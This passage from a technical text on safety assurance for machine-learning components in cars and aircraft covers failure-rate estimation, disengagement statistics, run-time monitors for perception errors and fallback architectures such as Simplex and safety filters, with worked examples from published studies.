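The estimates for rare situations are also fragile. Changing the prior from pessimistic to optimistic moved the estimate for clear days by less than 0.001 but raised the one for fog from 0.22 to 0.28. In another test, Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under other situations. They conclude that such mistakes mainly make the situations look alike and do not lead to overconfidence, but their formulas suggest that overconfidence is possible. If 10 percent of the clear-day results ended up under fog at dawn or dusk, about 424 easy cases would outnumber the 22 real ones. The estimate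 would rise from 0.25 to about 0.63, and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to less than 0.005.

The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten dimensions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which have little or no data. The method assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, although misses may cluster among people in dark clothing. CUBICS has no estimate for a situation that is not on the list.

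### Disengagements in California

Public road-test records can supply the exposure data that benchmarks lack. Companies that test self-driving cars in California have had to report the miles driven and any disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements reported by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019.

Their model describes each company's disengagements in month t by a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of separate events, with

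expected number = miles driven that month × e^(α + βt)

Mileage enters as a fixed multiplier, called an offset, so doubling the miles doubles the expected number of disengagements. α sets the company's starting rate per mile, and β is the slope. A negative β means disengagements per mile are falling, by about 7 percent a month if β is −0.072.

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, but real counts often vary more. Pan and colleagues measured this overdispersion with a factor φ, which should be about 1 if the model fits, and multiplied the standard error of each slope by √φ. The results were:

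| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | φ | Slope β | Corrected standard error | Change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

Adjusting for exposure changes how the companies rank. Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, while Zoox had about a quarter as many but seven times Waymo's rate.

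The correction for overdispersion matters most for Waymo. Before the correction, the standard error was 0.011 and the slope looked weakly negative. The corrected 95 percent interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.01, so the data do not show whether Waymo's rate fell. Cruise and Pony AI still have clearly negative slopes. Zoox drove fewer than 100,000 miles, too few to say much about its trend. The correction widens the intervals but does not explain the extra variation, which could come from changes in the fleet or routes.

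A disengagement is a weak proxy for danger because it often depends on the safety driver. A cautious driver takes over when the car would have coped, while an inattentive one fails to intervene in a dangerous manoeuvre, which is then not counted. Cruise's disengagement rate could have fallen because its software improved, its drivers learned to trust the car, or its routes became easier. Pan and colleagues also warn against pooling disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe.

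The figures no longer describe current software or fleets. Driverless robotaxis have no safety driver to take over, so a current comparison with human drivers would have to use crashes per mile, separated by severity, on the same roads at the same times. Accounts of individual accidents help engineers list causes, but engineers can't calculate a crash rate from them without knowing the miles driven.

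### Repairs, updates and old evidence

After release, engineers track failures through a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), which US military agencies have used since 1985. Somebody reports each failure on a standard form, and engineers look for the cause, correct it, and check whether the correction worked. For a learned component, the report should include the software version and the conditions in which the failure occurred, and the company needs a separate record of exposure.

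Many of the camera detector's misses would never be reported to such a system, because the radar finds the pedestrian and the car stops normally. Engineers can recover these cases by logging every disagreement between the two sensors. If both sensors miss a pedestrian, there is no disagreement to log, and there may be no report unless the car hits her.

Confirming that a correction worked takes more data than people tend to expect. Suppose engineers record 12 misses in 100,000 kilometres before an update and 6 in the same distance afterwards. The observed rate has halved, but if the update had changed nothing, the 18 misses would still split at least this favourably by chance about 12 percent of the time.

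Reliability growth models are based on falling failure rates and suit conventional software better than learned components. Correcting a faulty line of code usually leaves the rest of the program unchanged, but retraining a learned component can change its output for any input, so correcting one failure may introduce others. Pan and colleagues summarise a laboratory test in which researchers repeatedly attacked and retrained an image classifier, and its accuracy could fall before it recovered.

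Evidence about a learned component therefore stops applying when the component changes. Pan and colleagues advise treating an update as a repair: engineers record exactly which version is running, test the affected parts again and compare failure rates before and after. The 30,000 failure-free demands are evidence only about the old version. If they are recordings, the team can replay them on the new version in a day, provided that none went into the training data. Even then, if the team uses the same recordings to pick the best of many versions, its estimate will be too favourable.

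Evidence from the road is harder to replace. Engineers could give old results less weight, for example by counting 30,000 demands as 3,000, but how much less is a matter of judgement. CUBICS as published gives all results the same weight, regardless of their age.

Companies can't avoid the problem by leaving the detector unchanged. The National Academies expect systems in open environments to keep meeting new kinds of objects, and call for continually detecting them, collecting data and retraining. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 demands a month and the company retrains the detector every month. Supporting a claimed failure probability of 0.0001 per demand with field evidence would take at least 30,000 demands, or 30 months, so the company would replace each version before collecting enough evidence. A claim of 0.01 needs at least 300 demands, which the fleet meets in about nine days.

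## What run-time monitors check and how well they detect failures

Tests before release estimate how often the camera detector misses pedestrians, but they can't show whether it is missing one now. A run-time monitor has to estimate that during operation, when the right answer is unknown. A monitor that could locate pedestrians with certainty could replace the detector. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that true labels are often unavailable at run time, so engineers watch for changes in the inputs and predictions instead.

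### Three kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors by the inputs they should reject. The first kind rejects inputs from outside the operational design domain (ODD). The second rejects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data. The third rejects out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, on which the monitored model gives a wrong answer, whether or not they resemble the training data.

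| Monitor | What it checks | When it raises an alarm | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Operating conditions, such as position, speed or weather | A value is outside its specified range | Errors under permitted conditions |
| OOD | The input, before the model processes it | The input is unlike the training data | Errors on familiar inputs |
| OMS | The model's internal features or its output | They differ from those of correct answers | Errors with normal-looking features and output |

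Many methods published as OOD detectors use features from inside the model. Dario and colleagues count these as OMS monitors because an unusual feature may come from an unusual image or from the model processing an ordinary image incorrectly, and the monitor can't distinguish between the two.

They also treat the training data as lying inside the ODD, which has to be ensured. In their own experiment, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64 percent) they took from LARD, a public set of runway images, met the ODD they had specified, and they discarded the rest.

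### Range checks on position and attitude

The experiment concerns an aircraft that locates the runway in camera images while landing. A learned detector draws a box around the runway, and other software could use the box to calculate the aircraft's position.

The ODD monitor uses the aircraft's position, which could come from satellite navigation, and its attitude, which could come from inertial sensors. It compares six values with fixed ranges:

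| Value | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

If any value is out of range, the monitor rejects the image. For example, an aircraft 2 nautical miles out on the correct path, but rolled 12 degrees to one side, fails the check. The main attraction of rules like these is that engineers can verify them by conventional means.

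The check covers only part of the ODD, which also requires distinctive runway markings, an unobstructed view of the runway and clear daylight without fog or rain. Dario and colleagues could not check weather or lighting because the data set does not record them, so a foggy image passes if the aircraft is in the right place.

### Quantile limits on the image

The OOD monitor uses four properties of the image: brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It does not use position.

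1. Engineers calculate the four properties for every training image.
2. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to each property.
3. They set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example 1 percent.
4. During operation, the monitor calculates the same properties for each new image and rejects it if any of them is outside its limits.

Checking more properties raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose a monitor checks four properties and its limits exclude the lowest and highest 1 percent of training values for each. If the properties were independent, about 8 percent of images from the same distribution as the training data would fail at least one check (1 − 0.98⁴).

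Four averages over a whole image also leave out most of its content, so an image of a motorway could match a runway image on all four properties. Checking each property separately misses unusual combinations of individually normal values, such as a dark image with strong colours. Dario and colleagues chose this simple method to illustrate the principle and note that more complex methods exist.

### Boxes around internal features

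The OMS monitor uses box abstraction. For each object a detector reports, the monitor checks whether the list of numbers from the detector's last layer before the output resembles the lists for correct detections.

1. Engineers run the trained detector on the training images and record the list for every detection.
2. They keep only the lists that belong to correct detections.
3. They divide these lists into groups of similar ones, usually with a standard clustering method called k-means.
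4. For each group, they record the smallest and largest value of each number. These limits form the smallest box that contains the whole group.
5. During operation, the monitor accepts a detection if its list falls inside one of the boxes, and raises an alarm otherwise.

Suppose each list has two numbers, and correct detections cluster around (1, 1) and (9, 9). A single box around all of them would also contain (5, 5), although no correct detection was near it. Two smaller boxes, one around each cluster, would exclude that space.

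Step 2 matters because a single outlier can stretch a box. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested a one-box version on image classifiers in 54 scenarios. Leaving out the training images that the classifier got wrong raised the share of errors the monitor caught from 0.75 to 0.77 on average, while the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at 0.68. The gain is small, but the step removes very few images. One of the classifiers was wrong on only 127 of 50,000 training images.

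A box monitor checks the lists that belong to reported objects, so it has nothing to check if the detector reports nothing. This limitation matters in the braking system. In the runway experiment, designers could treat an empty output as an error because every image contains a runway, but most street images contain no pedestrian in the car's path, so the same rule would raise an alarm almost constantly.

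### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues score monitors by three metrics. For n images,

safety gain = (images on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects) / n

residual hazard = (images on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts) / n

availability cost = (images on which the model is right and the monitor rejects) / n

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate gives the share of errors caught, which is the monitor's coverage if the alarms come in time. All three metrics are shares of all images, so a safety gain of 0.05 means 50 caught errors per 1,000 images.

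The metrics count all errors equally, and the experiment defined errors strictly. A reported box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 percent of the area the two boxes covered together. A box of the right size, shifted sideways by a fifth of its width, reaches only 67 percent, so it counts as an error just as a box on the wrong part of the landscape does.

### The runway experiment

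Dario and colleagues trained YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of 5 others. They split the data by runway because images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have made the validation too easy. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of another 79 runways, with each image showing one runway.

Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of the test images. The paper also reports that it found 78.1 percent of the runways, which would imply errors on at least 21.9 percent of the images, so the two figures probably come from different settings. The first four columns below are the paper's, and the last two follow from them:

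| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 23% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 20% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 20% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 37% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 37% |
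| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 35% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 48% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors. They also wrongly rejected 31.1 percent of all images, raising more than three false alarms for every error they caught.

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the errors. The ODD and OOD monitors were hardly better than random rejection on this test set, as the last two columns show. Only the OMS monitor was clearly better, catching 20 percent of the errors while rejecting 10.6 percent of the images. The detector was wrong on 17.7 percent of the images that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20.2 percent before monitoring.

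The ODD monitor is meant to keep the system within the conditions that its designers analysed. The detector performed almost as well outside the permitted ranges as inside them, and each correct answer outside them counts as lost availability, even though nobody had promised that the system would work there. An engineer might accept that loss on principle, but the errors the monitor prevented do not justify it.

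Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because the gain from combining them nearly matches the sum of their separate gains. For all three monitors, the separate gains sum to 0.127, and the combined gain was 0.097. If the monitors caught errors independently, the combined gain would be about 0.102. The monitors therefore overlap about as much as unrelated monitors would, which is a weaker result than complementarity suggests but better than if all three caught the same errors.

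### Results on corrupted images

For a second test, the researchers altered the 2,212 images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The changes left the position and attitude data as they were, so the ODD monitor could not detect them. This selection of the results shows each monitor's rejections as a share of the images the detector got wrong and of those it got right:

| Corruption and severity | Detector wrong | OOD monitor: wrong / right images rejected | OMS monitor: wrong / right images rejected |
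|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, medium | 45% | 99% / 98% | 28% / 16% |
| Defocus blur, large | 62% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 40% |
| Fog, small | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Fog, large | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Gaussian noise, large | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The OOD monitor left almost no residual hazard for severe noise, defocus blur or brightness, but only by rejecting nearly every image. In heavy fog, the detector was still right on 71 percent of the images, and the monitor rejected almost all of those too. The monitor is designed to detect abnormal images, not to predict whether the detector will be right on them. With medium frosted blur, it failed to detect most of the abnormal images.

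The OMS monitor did much worse under heavy noise than on the ordinary images. It rejected 46 percent of the images that the detector got right and only 6 percent of those the detector got wrong, so its alarms were worse than random. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the model, since whatever disturbs the model also disturbs the monitor. Empty outputs may also be part of the reason, because the monitor has no features to check if noise makes the detector report no runway.

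These results support putting the OOD monitor first, so that it removes clearly abnormal images before the OMS monitor checks the rest. The researchers accept the high rejection rate for corrupted images because such corruption is rare. This reasoning would not hold at an airport with frequent fog. For ordinary images, they conclude that the current monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

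### Confidence, distance and disagreement

The simplest of the other monitors uses a confidence threshold. A classifier gives each class a probability, and the monitor raises an alarm if the highest one is too low, for example below 0.8. This takes almost no computing time, but it doesn't catch errors the classifier makes with high confidence. It also usually can't catch a missed pedestrian, because there is no score to check.

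Distance scores measure how far the model's internal features are from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, is

d(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

where e(x) is the list of features for input x, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Dividing by the variation matters because a difference of 6 is large for a feature that rarely strays by more than 2 and negligible for one that varies by 100. With a single feature whose average is 10 and whose standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away, and d is 9. Another method, k-nearest neighbours, measures the distance to the k most similar training examples, which avoids assuming that each class forms one compact cloud.

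In an ensemble, engineers train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor for automated vehicles that compares several different perception models. A majority of the models must confirm each object within a zone around the vehicle, and the monitor raises a flag if their results differ by more than the limits derived from a hazard analysis. As with the camera and the radar, a common cause can still make all the models wrong at once.

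Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. Engineers run the model on labelled calibration data and choose a margin large enough for the set to contain the right answer in, for example, 95 percent of cases. During operation, a large set is a warning. If the set for an object at the kerb is {pedestrian, post}, the ambiguity is a reason for the decision software to slow the vehicle. The 95 percent holds on average if new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. If a tenth of the inputs came at night, the sets could contain the right answer 97 percent of the time by day and only 77 percent at night and still meet the target.

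### Checks over time

A temporal consistency check raises an alarm if a detected object disappears for one image and comes back, or changes class from one image to the next. It relies on facts about the physical world, such as that pedestrians don't vanish from the middle of a road. The check would catch this kind of flicker but would miss a pedestrian the detector never finds, because that failure causes no inconsistency between images in the detector's output.

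Monitors can also check whether a system's outputs are consistent with each other. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors for driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. If the text mentions stopping for a pedestrian but the planned path continues, the two are inconsistent. In a set of 15 unsafe plans, 10 were inconsistent with the stated reasoning, and the monitors flagged between 6 and 9 of those, depending on which model judged the consistency. The other 5 unsafe plans matched the reasoning, so a consistency check would not be expected to find them. False alarms were common in a second set of 9 unsafe and 91 safe plans. Both sets are too small to give precise detection or false-alarm rates.

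A monitor can also estimate the probability that something will go wrong soon. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, use a hidden Markov model, which describes a system as moving between states that the monitor can't observe directly. For a landing aircraft, the states might record where a ground vehicle is, while the observations are what the camera reports. The monitor works out how likely each state is, given all observations so far, and calculates

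risk = Σ P(state | observations) × P(violation within the next h steps | state)

The probabilities of moving between states come from simulation runs and are uncertain, so Skurka and colleagues give each one a range and use the highest risk that the ranges allow. Suppose the probability that a vehicle is on the runway is between 0.10 and 0.25, and the risk of a violation is 0.6 if it is there and 0.02 if it is not. The estimated risk is then between 0.078 and 0.165. With an alarm threshold of 0.1, their monitor raises an alarm because it uses the upper value, while a monitor that used the lower value would not.

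The paper proves that the estimate is never lower than an ideal monitor's, as long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges. It also reports better accuracy than monitors learned from the same amount of data without such a model. The method assumes that engineers know the possible states and which moves between them can occur, so it cannot account for a kind of vehicle behaviour that nobody included.

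### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should not be judged by how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, as researchers mostly did for years, because unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones a model gets wrong. A model often generalises to unfamiliar images, so a monitor that rejects them discards correct answers. The model also makes mistakes on familiar images, which a monitor that checks only for unfamiliarity will accept.

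The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is also hard to define. In one experiment, brightening the images given to a classifier reduced its accuracy from 94 percent to 80, then to 55 and 38 percent as the brightness increased. It is not obvious at which point the images became out-of-distribution. A monitor that rejected every image at the first increase in brightness, where accuracy was 80 percent, would reject about four correct answers for each wrong one. By contrast, the correctness of the model's answer is well defined for any labeled image.

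To test how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD monitor, using their knowledge of which data set each image came from. They paired each of three familiar sets of small images with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with altered images (brightness, blur or coarse pixels) and three with adversarial attacks. Testing each pairing with two network designs gave 54 scenarios.

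Even with images from new classes, which the classifier can't label correctly, the perfect monitor missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors in at least half of the scenarios. All of these missed errors were on familiar images. The monitor did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many of the classifier's correct answers.

The result for new classes depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, and such images may be much rarer on the road. Suppose 1 percent of images show something new, and the model gets all of those wrong and 5 percent of the rest. In 10,000 images, it would make 100 errors on new objects and 495 on familiar ones, so a perfect detector of new objects would catch only 17 percent of the errors.

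Guérin and colleagues then ranked six real monitors by both standards, and the rankings differed. Box abstraction caught the largest share of the classifiers' errors, but it had no such advantage when they scored the monitors on detecting unfamiliar images. An engineer who relied on published OOD results could therefore choose the wrong monitor. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, also counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from.

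Unfamiliarity may still matter when the model answers correctly, because a correct answer on an input unlike anything in the training data may be luck. Engineers know from testing roughly how often the model fails on familiar inputs, but they have no such figure for a new kind of input. Dario and colleagues take this view when they describe rejecting out-of-distribution inputs as a precaution. This argument supports having such a monitor, but not judging its effect on safety by how many unfamiliar inputs it finds.

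### Methods that answer a different question

Common methods are also poor even at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a distance score shows whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and a confidence score shows whether the model is unsure which known class to choose. Neither shows whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network that learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

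In one demonstration, researchers trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A monitor that used the Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar images had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the network's features for the two largely overlapped.

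Monitors that rely on confidence scores also did badly. Li and colleagues tested them on 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of familiar images. On average, the monitors also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images.

They examined several remedies:

- Larger models help slowly. Even with a very large network trained on images from the internet, a simple classifier that had seen both familiar and unfamiliar examples could not fully separate them, and left an error of more than 5 percent. The researchers call this irreducible, although a more complex classifier might do somewhat better.
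- Ensembles and related methods measure uncertainty about the model's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, even though new kinds of object remain just as new.
- Training the model to be unsure about a collection of outliers improves detection of similar outliers. In their test, it also cut accuracy on altered but recognisable images by more than 10 percent, so the monitor improved at the expense of the component it was protecting.
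- Generative models estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, but a low probability doesn't show that the input came from elsewhere. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of −3 is very improbable among familiar data, yet it is about 3,000 times more probable there than among the unfamiliar data.

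These criticisms are weaker if engineers use the scores to detect errors. Li and colleagues show that models are often unsure about familiar photographs that contain several objects. Flagging such a photograph is a false alarm for an OOD monitor, but it may be useful for an OMS monitor, because the model is more likely to be wrong when several labels could apply. Neither monitor detects the error when a network confidently classifies an aeroplane as a cat.

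### Assumptions that nobody can check in advance

The National Academies recommend that every learned component have its own novelty detector, but explain that such detectors will never be perfect because networks learn only the features that help with their training task. If every vehicle in the training data has wheels, a network gains little from representing wheels separately. Its features for a snowmobile may then match those for a small car, in which case the detector would not flag the snowmobile as novel. Training on more varied data makes this less likely but does not guarantee that the data vary in every way that matters.

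Estimating how well a novelty detector works is also difficult. Engineers need novel objects to test it on, but once they have collected some, they usually want to train the model on them, and then the objects are no longer novel. They can hold some back for testing. If the detector flags all 300 of 300 held-back objects, the rule of three supports a claim that it misses fewer than 1 percent of similar novel objects. The claim does not cover objects that nobody thought to collect, which are the ones the detector is meant to catch.

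According to Finding 3-7 of the National Academies, the validity of learned components depends on the assumption that the training data cover all the important ways in which novel inputs, and inputs from outside the operating domain, will differ. Engineers cannot check this assumption before deployment. The problem is somewhat smaller for monitors of the operating domain, because designers defined the boundary themselves and can collect examples from all around it, such as light fog, heavy fog and dusk. The National Academies suggest having independent teams specify and collect the test data, to reduce the risk that designers and testers overlook the same thing.

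### Monitors trained on missed objects

Some recent monitors learn directly from the detector's past errors instead of checking whether an input is familiar. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether an object detector had missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, after converting each set to a vector of 64 numbers. It accepts the image if the two vectors point in similar directions and rejects it otherwise.

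Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3 percent of the people in 2,693 ordinary photographs. With the monitor's threshold set to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on separate validation images, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. With three methods designed for OOD detection, the figure was only 65.1 to 65.5 percent, which supports Guérin's argument that detecting errors requires a different approach.

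The new monitor's advantage mostly disappeared on unfamiliar images, although Zimmermann and colleagues describe their lead as large. Across six altered domains, including cartoons, paintings and bad weather, the detector found 34.2 percent of the people in accepted images with the new monitor and 32.8 percent with the best of the three rival monitors. In sketches, two of the rivals did better. A detector that finds only about a third of the people is not safe with any of these monitors. The measure can also overstate how well a monitor works if it rejects crowded images, because detectors tend to miss many people in them.

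In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) studied objects that a detector missed in lidar data. Their monitor calculates five statistics, such as the average and the maximum, for each group of features in the detector's early layers. A small network then processes these statistics over four successive frames, or 1.5 seconds. The monitor uses several frames on the premise that a miss often develops gradually, as when a parked vehicle comes to hide a cyclist.

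The test used 6,019 frames from 150 drives. In 918 of these frames, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car, or misplaced one by more than 3 metres.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of error frames |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Learned monitor, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
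| Learned monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free frames that the monitor flagged. Using the highest confidence score was worse than guessing, probably because frames with many objects tend to contain both a very confident detection and a missed object. Using several frames helped only slightly.

The monitor could also predict errors 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it detected current ones, which would give the car more time to react. Yatbaz and colleagues caution that some of this predictive performance may come from errors that persist from one frame to the next.

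The monitor's usefulness depends on its alarm threshold, because catching more errors also means raising more false alarms. When set to catch 50 percent of error frames, it raised false alarms on 24 percent of error-free frames. The false-alarm rate rose to 50 percent when the monitor was set to catch 80 percent of error frames, and to 76 percent when it was set to catch 95 percent. At that last setting, it raised about 3,900 false alarms while detecting about 870 errors. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

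## What the system does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the system has a safe response and enough time to carry it out. Naveed and colleagues describe the ordinary operation of machine-learning systems, in which a monitor alerts engineers, who repair the model during maintenance. A car approaching a pedestrian has two or three seconds to respond, so its designers have to build in a safe response beforehand.

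### The time budget

The system has to detect the problem, decide what to do, switch to the fallback and complete the manoeuvre. Suppose the car in the braking example is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second). Its monitor needs three images, taken a tenth of a second apart, to raise an alarm, and the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s².

| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
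| Detection: three images | 0.3 s | 4.2 m |
| Decision to brake | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| Switching: brake pressure builds up | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| Manoeuvre: braking to a stop | 2.0 s | 13.8 m |
| Total | 2.6 s | about 22 m |

With v for speed, t for the delay before braking and a for the deceleration, the distance is

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

If the pedestrian is 25 metres away when the first of the three images arrives, the car stops about 3 metres short of her, and braking could start 0.2 seconds later without the car hitting her. A monitor that needed nine images would delay braking by another 0.6 seconds, and the car would hit her at about 31 kilometres per hour. If the car with the slow monitor were travelling at 30 kilometres per hour, it would stop in 15 metres. Designers who cannot make a monitor faster can limit the car's speed instead.

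Aircraft designers have to make the same calculation. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM, requires them to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

### The Simplex architecture

Many designs for run-time assurance, in which a monitor can take control from an unverified component, go back to the Simplex architecture of the computer scientist Lui Sha. It works in a repeating cycle:

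1. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A simple, verified safety controller has its own action ready, such as braking.
3. A decision module checks whether the proposed action would keep the system in the recoverable set, the states from which the safety controller can still prevent harm.
4. If so, the system carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the safety controller takes over.
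5. The high-performance controller gets control back when its actions are acceptable again.

The recoverable set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. A car 5 metres from a pedestrian at 50 kilometres per hour has not hit anybody, but no controller can stop it in time. If the safety controller needs 0.2 seconds to build up brake pressure, a state in the example is recoverable when the distance to the pedestrian is at least 0.2v + v²/14, or 16.6 metres at that speed. Because the car covers 1.4 metres between checks, a decision module that runs every tenth of a second has to switch to the safety controller at about 18 metres, or sooner if the high-performance controller might accelerate before the next check.

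*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) proves that, under three conditions, every action the system takes meets the safety constraints, whatever the high-performance controller proposes. The system must start in the recoverable set. From every state in that set, the safety controller must have a safe action that keeps the system there. The decision module must never accept an unsafe action, although it may reject safe ones. For the guarantee to keep the car safe over time, the constraints must also rule out actions that are harmless now but leave too little room to brake later.

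Switching back also needs care. If the module used 18 metres as the limit in both directions, a car near that distance might alternate between the controllers several times a second. ASTM calls this chattering and advises designers to prevent it. They can use two limits, so that the safety controller takes over at 18 metres and gives control back only at 25. ASTM also requires that the switch cause no harmful jolt.

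### What engineers have to verify

Under F3269, engineers must develop four parts as rigorously as the hazard requires: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The input manager checks incoming data before the other parts use them, for example by marking a compass heading of 400 degrees as invalid. The fifth part, which ASTM calls the complex function, can be a learned component that nobody has verified to aviation standards.

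This division makes it easier to update the camera detector, because the evidence for the monitor and recovery function remains valid if they are unchanged. ASTM lists cheaper and faster updates among the benefits. The engineers would still have to test the new detector, because a worse one would trigger the fallback more often. ASTM also warns against using run-time assurance to make up for poor design.

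The guarantee holds only in conditions for which engineers have verified both the monitor and the recovery function. If they have verified the monitor on wet and dry roads but the braking manoeuvre only on dry ones, the guarantee does not cover wet roads. ASTM requires designers to identify these conditions and to use the system only within them.

The approach also assumes that the verified parts are simpler than the component they guard. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists this as a potential problem. The problem is serious for pedestrian detection, because a monitor that checks for missed people has to solve much of the detector's own task.

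ASTM's first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. ASTM approved the current edition in July 2021 and still lists it as active. This edition may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems, and it allows a person to act as the complex function or as a recovery function. Designers derive requirements from it, but following it does not certify an aircraft. The aviation authority decides whether to accept the result.

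### Safety filters

Simplex replaces one controller with another. A safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge and changes its command only as far as necessary. At each step it looks for the command u that

minimises |u − u_learned|, provided that the next state is recoverable

Suppose the learned controller commands 5 degrees of steering to the left, but anything over 3 degrees would take the car too close to a parked lorry. The filter reduces the command to 3 degrees and leaves the speed alone, whereas a Simplex system would switch both the steering and the brakes to the safety controller. The short program that keeps the camera detector from slowing the car by more than 10 kilometres per hour is also a simple filter.

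Filters interrupt the system less, but they must reliably calculate at every moment which commands are permissible. When no command is permissible, the system needs another fallback. A filter can also interrupt a manoeuvre partway through. If it allows only part of a swerve, the car may end up stopped behind the obstacle that the learned controller was steering around.

Bansal and colleagues tested an approach between the two. When their safety layer rejects an action, it sends the violated limits, such as the location of an obstacle, back to the learned planner and requests a new plan. If the new plan also fails the check, the safety layer brakes. In simulation, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle that the planner had initially missed. The paper reports no runs in the same simulator without this feedback, so the result does not show how much the feedback contributed.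 The result also depended on a planner that changed lanes early enough.

### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

In an early demonstration with a learned component, part of a project for the US military research agency DARPA, engineers at the avionics company Collins Aerospace used a neural network to help guide an aircraft on the ground. The network estimated from camera images how far the aircraft was from the centreline, and the control system steered by this estimate.

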